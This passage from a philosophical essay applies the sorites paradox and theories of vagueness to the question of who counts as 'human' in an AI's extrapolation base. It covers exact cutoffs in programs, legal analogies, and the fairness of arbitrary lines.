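People can leave the matter open because nobody makes them answer about everyone in the row. Tzouvaras (2026) builds on this idea in *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox*. His theory covers things that change so slowly that an observer who looks at two consecutive moments always gives the same verdict at both. Her verdict can change only while she is not watching. For example, a man's friends never see him become bald, but they may call him bald after a year apart.

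A program that checks all 10,001 people in order has no such gaps. If it counts person 0 as human and always gives neighbours the same verdict, it will also count person 10,000 as human. To avoid this, it must give at least one pair of neighbours different verdicts.

Suppose that a program, its data and any random numbers it uses are held fixed. If its output is "include" for person 0 and something else for person 10,000, there must be a first person for whom the output is not "include". This argument requires only that each output either is or is not "include", which anyone can check by reading it. The similar argument for a hidden boundary of "human" relies on the stronger assumption that every statement about who is human is true or false.

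The program does not have to choose between "include" and "exclude". It can also give someone a weight or refer her case to somebody else, but each of these designs has boundaries of its own:

| Design | What happens along the row | Exact boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | Include, then exclude | The last person included |
| Deferral | Include, then defer, then exclude | The last person included and the last person deferred |
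| Weights | The weight falls from 1 to 0 | The last person with weight 1 and the last with any weight |
| Random cutoff | The chance of inclusion falls from 1 to 0 | The last person certain of inclusion, the last with any chance, and the cutoff drawn in each run |

Crashing or running out of time doesn't avoid the problem either, since the AI would go ahead without that person's wishes. Telling a language model to "count all humans" without defining "human" wouldn't help. The instruction would be vague, but the model would still return one answer about each person in each run. The model might even draw several boundaries, if it included stage 5, excluded stage 6 and included stage 7.

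None of this supports epistemicism, because the program will have exact boundaries whichever theory of vagueness its designers believe. Similarly, a thermostat that turns on the heating at 19 degrees does not show that "cold" stops applying at 19 degrees. The designers can, however, choose how much changes at each boundary. Under a single cutoff of 6, Vera has a vote and Omar, at stage 7, has none. If their votes equal their degrees, she has 5/11 of a vote and he has 4/11.

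### Choosing a line on purpose

If the program will have a line anyway, the designers might as well choose a good one. The philosopher Mosdell argues that acting as if boundaries were sharp is good practical reasoning and needs no hidden fact to justify it. In Bolton's example, a pot of tea does not become brewed at exactly three minutes, but two people may agree to pour it then because they have to pour it at some point. Neither has to believe that three minutes is the true boundary, or that there is one.

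Bolton adds that such agreements hold only in their own context. Two friends putting up a shelf may agree to call a screw "long" if it is at least two inches, but they can't expect a stranger to know this, and they may draw the line elsewhere for their next project. An extrapolation run in several rounds, perhaps decades apart, would need a line that still holds after the conversation in which somebody chose it.

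According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we judge a proposed sharp definition by its simplicity, conservativeness and fruitfulness, not by whether it is true. A conservative definition keeps most existing usage, so it would put the line somewhere among the borderline people, as all eleven cutoffs do. The simplest rule, "no artificial parts", would exclude the man with the pacemaker. The criterion that could distinguish between the cutoffs is fruitfulness, which depends on what the definition is for.

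Lawyers have a lot of experience with such decisions. The main example in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* (Silk 2019) is a judge who must decide whether an ordinance banning vehicles from a park covers skateboards. She has reason to allow skateboards if the lawmakers wanted to reduce pollution, but to ban them if the aim was to reduce overcrowding. Scott Soames argues that an epistemicist judge couldn't decide the two cases differently, because she would have to ask whether a skateboard is probably a vehicle and give the same answer both times. Silk replies that, for an epistemicist, the way people use a word fixes its boundary, and the lawmakers' purpose may be part of how they used "vehicle".

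Silk argues more broadly that a theory of vagueness leaves most practical questions in law open. To show this, he constructs an epistemicist philosophy of law that allows judges to decide borderline cases either way. He also constructs one that forbids this for contextualists, who think that the standards for vague words shift with the situation. In each case, the result comes from a principle he adds about what judges may do.

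The same seems true of the AI. The epistemicist AI chose the small, reversible trial, which Williams's theory of indeterminacy ruled out. This practical difference depends on a principle Williams added, that an option is wrong if it is wrong on every precisification. A designer could agree with him that there is no hidden fact and still reject that principle.

The designers could therefore ask what the extrapolation base is for. One of Yudkowsky's reasons for including everybody was that people would then have less cause to fight over who builds the AI. This reason favours a high cutoff, since borderline cases of "human" can fight too. But it also favours including anyone at stage 11 who could fight, even though the word "human" clearly excludes them. A purpose can give designers a reason to move the line in one direction without determining where they should stop.

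### Matching theories of vagueness to styles of design

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that AI developers already rely on theories of vagueness without noticing it. They discuss the vagueness of "safe", but their argument applies to any word in a system's specification. They match each of three theories with a different attitude to values and a different kind of feedback.

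| Theory | Attitude to values | Feedback it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | There is a best answer, and we are uncertain about it | Learning people's preferences from their behaviour |
| Ontic incomparabilism (the world itself gives no reason to prefer one boundary) | Values are plural, and no single scheme can capture them | Refusing systems that impose one |
| Semantic indeterminism (a community's agreement fixes meaning, as far as anything does) | Concepts such as fairness are fuzzy | Measuring whether outcomes are equitable |

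The first match is partly right, because an engineer who tries to learn what people want from what they do usually assumes that there is something definite to learn. But Dobbe and colleagues say that on the epistemicist view more information may reveal the boundary. Kerr and Scharp hold that view, while Williamson says that more information cannot reveal the boundary to human inquirers. Dobbe and colleagues also say that epistemicists must rank any two options as better, worse or equal. Bivalence does not require this. It makes "A is better than B", "B is better than A" and "they are equally good" each true or false, and all three could be false.

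The other two matches are looser. Supervaluationists would agree that nothing gives us a reason to prefer one exact boundary for "heap", but they think this is because of language rather than the world. As an example of semantic indeterminism, Dobbe and colleagues imagine Persians and Romans confidently using different cutoffs for "heap", whereas the AI's difficulty with Vera would arise within one community. Their scheme puts fuzzy logic in the same category, so it doesn't separate degree theories from supervaluationism, although the two can give different results in the vote.

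If Silk is right, we shouldn't expect a tight match between theories of vagueness and design choices. A supervaluationist could build a system that learns preferences, and an epistemicist could refuse to build one. Dobbe and colleagues speak only of an "affinity" in the first case, which is weaker than an implication.

Their main conclusion does not depend on the matches. They argue that mathematics alone cannot resolve this kind of vagueness, because somebody has to decide whom a system serves and which differences matter. In their view, the people affected should take part in that decision, developers should give them ways to object, and not building the system should remain an option if people still disagree. The argument about programs supports the claim about mathematics. A formal specification can guarantee that the AI draws an exact line, but it is equally formal whether the line comes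 after stage 5 or stage 6.

Public deliberation also has to end in a specification. Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge this in what they call the dilemma of inclusion and resolution, in which developers must involve enough people to be legitimate and still arrive at a workable set of requirements. Dobbe and colleagues would settle in advance whatever would otherwise stop the system from working, and leave the rest to the people affected. By that test, who belongs to the base has to be settled in advance, because the AI cannot combine anyone's wishes until it has a base.

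### Does an arbitrary line wrong the people just outside it?

Suppose the designers choose stage 6. Omar, at stage 7, asks what difference between him and Vera justifies giving her a vote and him none, and nobody can name one. The line is arbitrary in the sense that the designers have no reason to put it after stage 6 rather than after stage 7, even if they have good reasons to put it somewhere in that region.

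Voting ages are arbitrary in the same way. Nobody thinks people become wiser overnight when they turn 18, but few think the rule wrongs someone a day too young. A country needs some rule, officials can apply this one to everybody without judging individuals, and anyone too young this year will soon be old enough.

Unlike a child's exclusion from voting, Omar's exclusion may well be permanent, because people who go on replacing parts of themselves move further from the line. The designers also cannot tell him that somebody in his position had to lose all influence. The program needed an exact boundary, but with weights he would have had only slightly less influence than Vera. They may have had good reasons to reject weights, for instance that being partly human does not make someone's wishes matter less. But if that was their reason, it is hard to see how they could justify ignoring his wishes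 entirely.

A line is also much harder to defend if the people who drew it knew which outcome it would produce. In the original vote, a designer who chooses 5 rather than 6 has chosen policy A. She may sincerely prefer round numbers, but Omar can't tell. She could reduce the suspicion by fixing the line before anyone knows the votes, or by using the median cutoff or a random draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that judges decide borderline crimes by a lottery weighted by how close each case comes to being a clear crime, since their verdicts may otherwise depend on irrelevant things such as what they had for lunch.

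The encyclopedia also reports Hrafn Asgeirsson's argument for not giving up on judgement so quickly. He accepts that a judge is no better than anyone else at saying whether a borderline case *is* drunk driving, but he thinks that someone who knows what the legislators intended could be better at saying whether it *should count* as drunk driving. Omar could reasonably ask for a hearing on whether he should count. It might turn up a reason to include him, such as that he will have to live with the chosen policy just as Vera will. If so, leaving him out would be a mistake and not just an arbitrary choice.

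Publishing an exact line would also make it easier to exploit. David Lanius thinks the vagueness of "drunk" is useful because drivers who don't know exactly where the limit is stay well below it. If everyone knew that stage 6 was the last to count, people could time their surgery around the vote, and a clinic could offer to take a rich client back from stage 7 to stage 6 for the day of the count.

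### Letting the clear members decide

The designers may prefer to ask the people who are already clearly included instead of choosing a line themselves. Legislators do something similar when they use vague language and leave hard cases to judges. Silk and Soames agree that this can be valuable, because a judge who sees the facts of a case may know more than the legislators did. The 101 unenhanced people, once extrapolated, would also know more than the designers and have thought longer.

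But someone has to decide who the clear members are, and higher-order vagueness makes that uncertain too. The two people at stage 1, for example, have had very little replaced. If the designers consult only people at stage 0, they have already used a cutoff of 0 to decide who helps choose the cutoff.

In a close vote, the result can depend on who chooses the cutoff. Suppose people care only about the policies and support whichever cutoff makes their own side win. The unenhanced favour A by 56 to 45, so they choose a cutoff of 5 or lower, and A wins. If everyone up to stage 5 helps choose the cutoff, A's supporters still have a majority, 56 to 55, and A wins again. If Vera's stage is included too, B's supporters have a majority of 57 to 56, so the group chooses a cutoff of 6 or higher, and B wins. Deferring the choice therefore reproduces the original table exactly, except that the line now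 separates the people who choose the cutoff from those who don't.

Extrapolated people might be more principled than that. Suppose 80 of the 101 unenhanced people would, on reflection, include anyone who can hold a conversation and make her own plans, whichever policy this helped. Even if all 20 borderline people opposed this rule, it would pass by 80 to 41. It would pass whichever of the eleven groups voted, so the designers wouldn't need to know exactly who the clear members were. Before relying on deferral, they could test whether every plausible starting group would adopt the same rule. If so, deferring to any of them is safe. If not, the designers would be choosing the rule when they chose the group.

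The test covers a single decision, but Yudkowsky expects later rounds to revisit who belongs, and repeated decisions can drift. Suppose each group admits the people one stage beyond its most enhanced members, because the difference seems too small to matter. The unenhanced admit stage 1, the enlarged group admits stage 2, and after eleven rounds the base includes stage 11, which the first group would have rejected outright. Each vote repeats a step of the sorites argument. The first group could prevent this drift by fixing the rule permanently, but then everyone who joined later would live under a definition of "human" they had no part in choosing.
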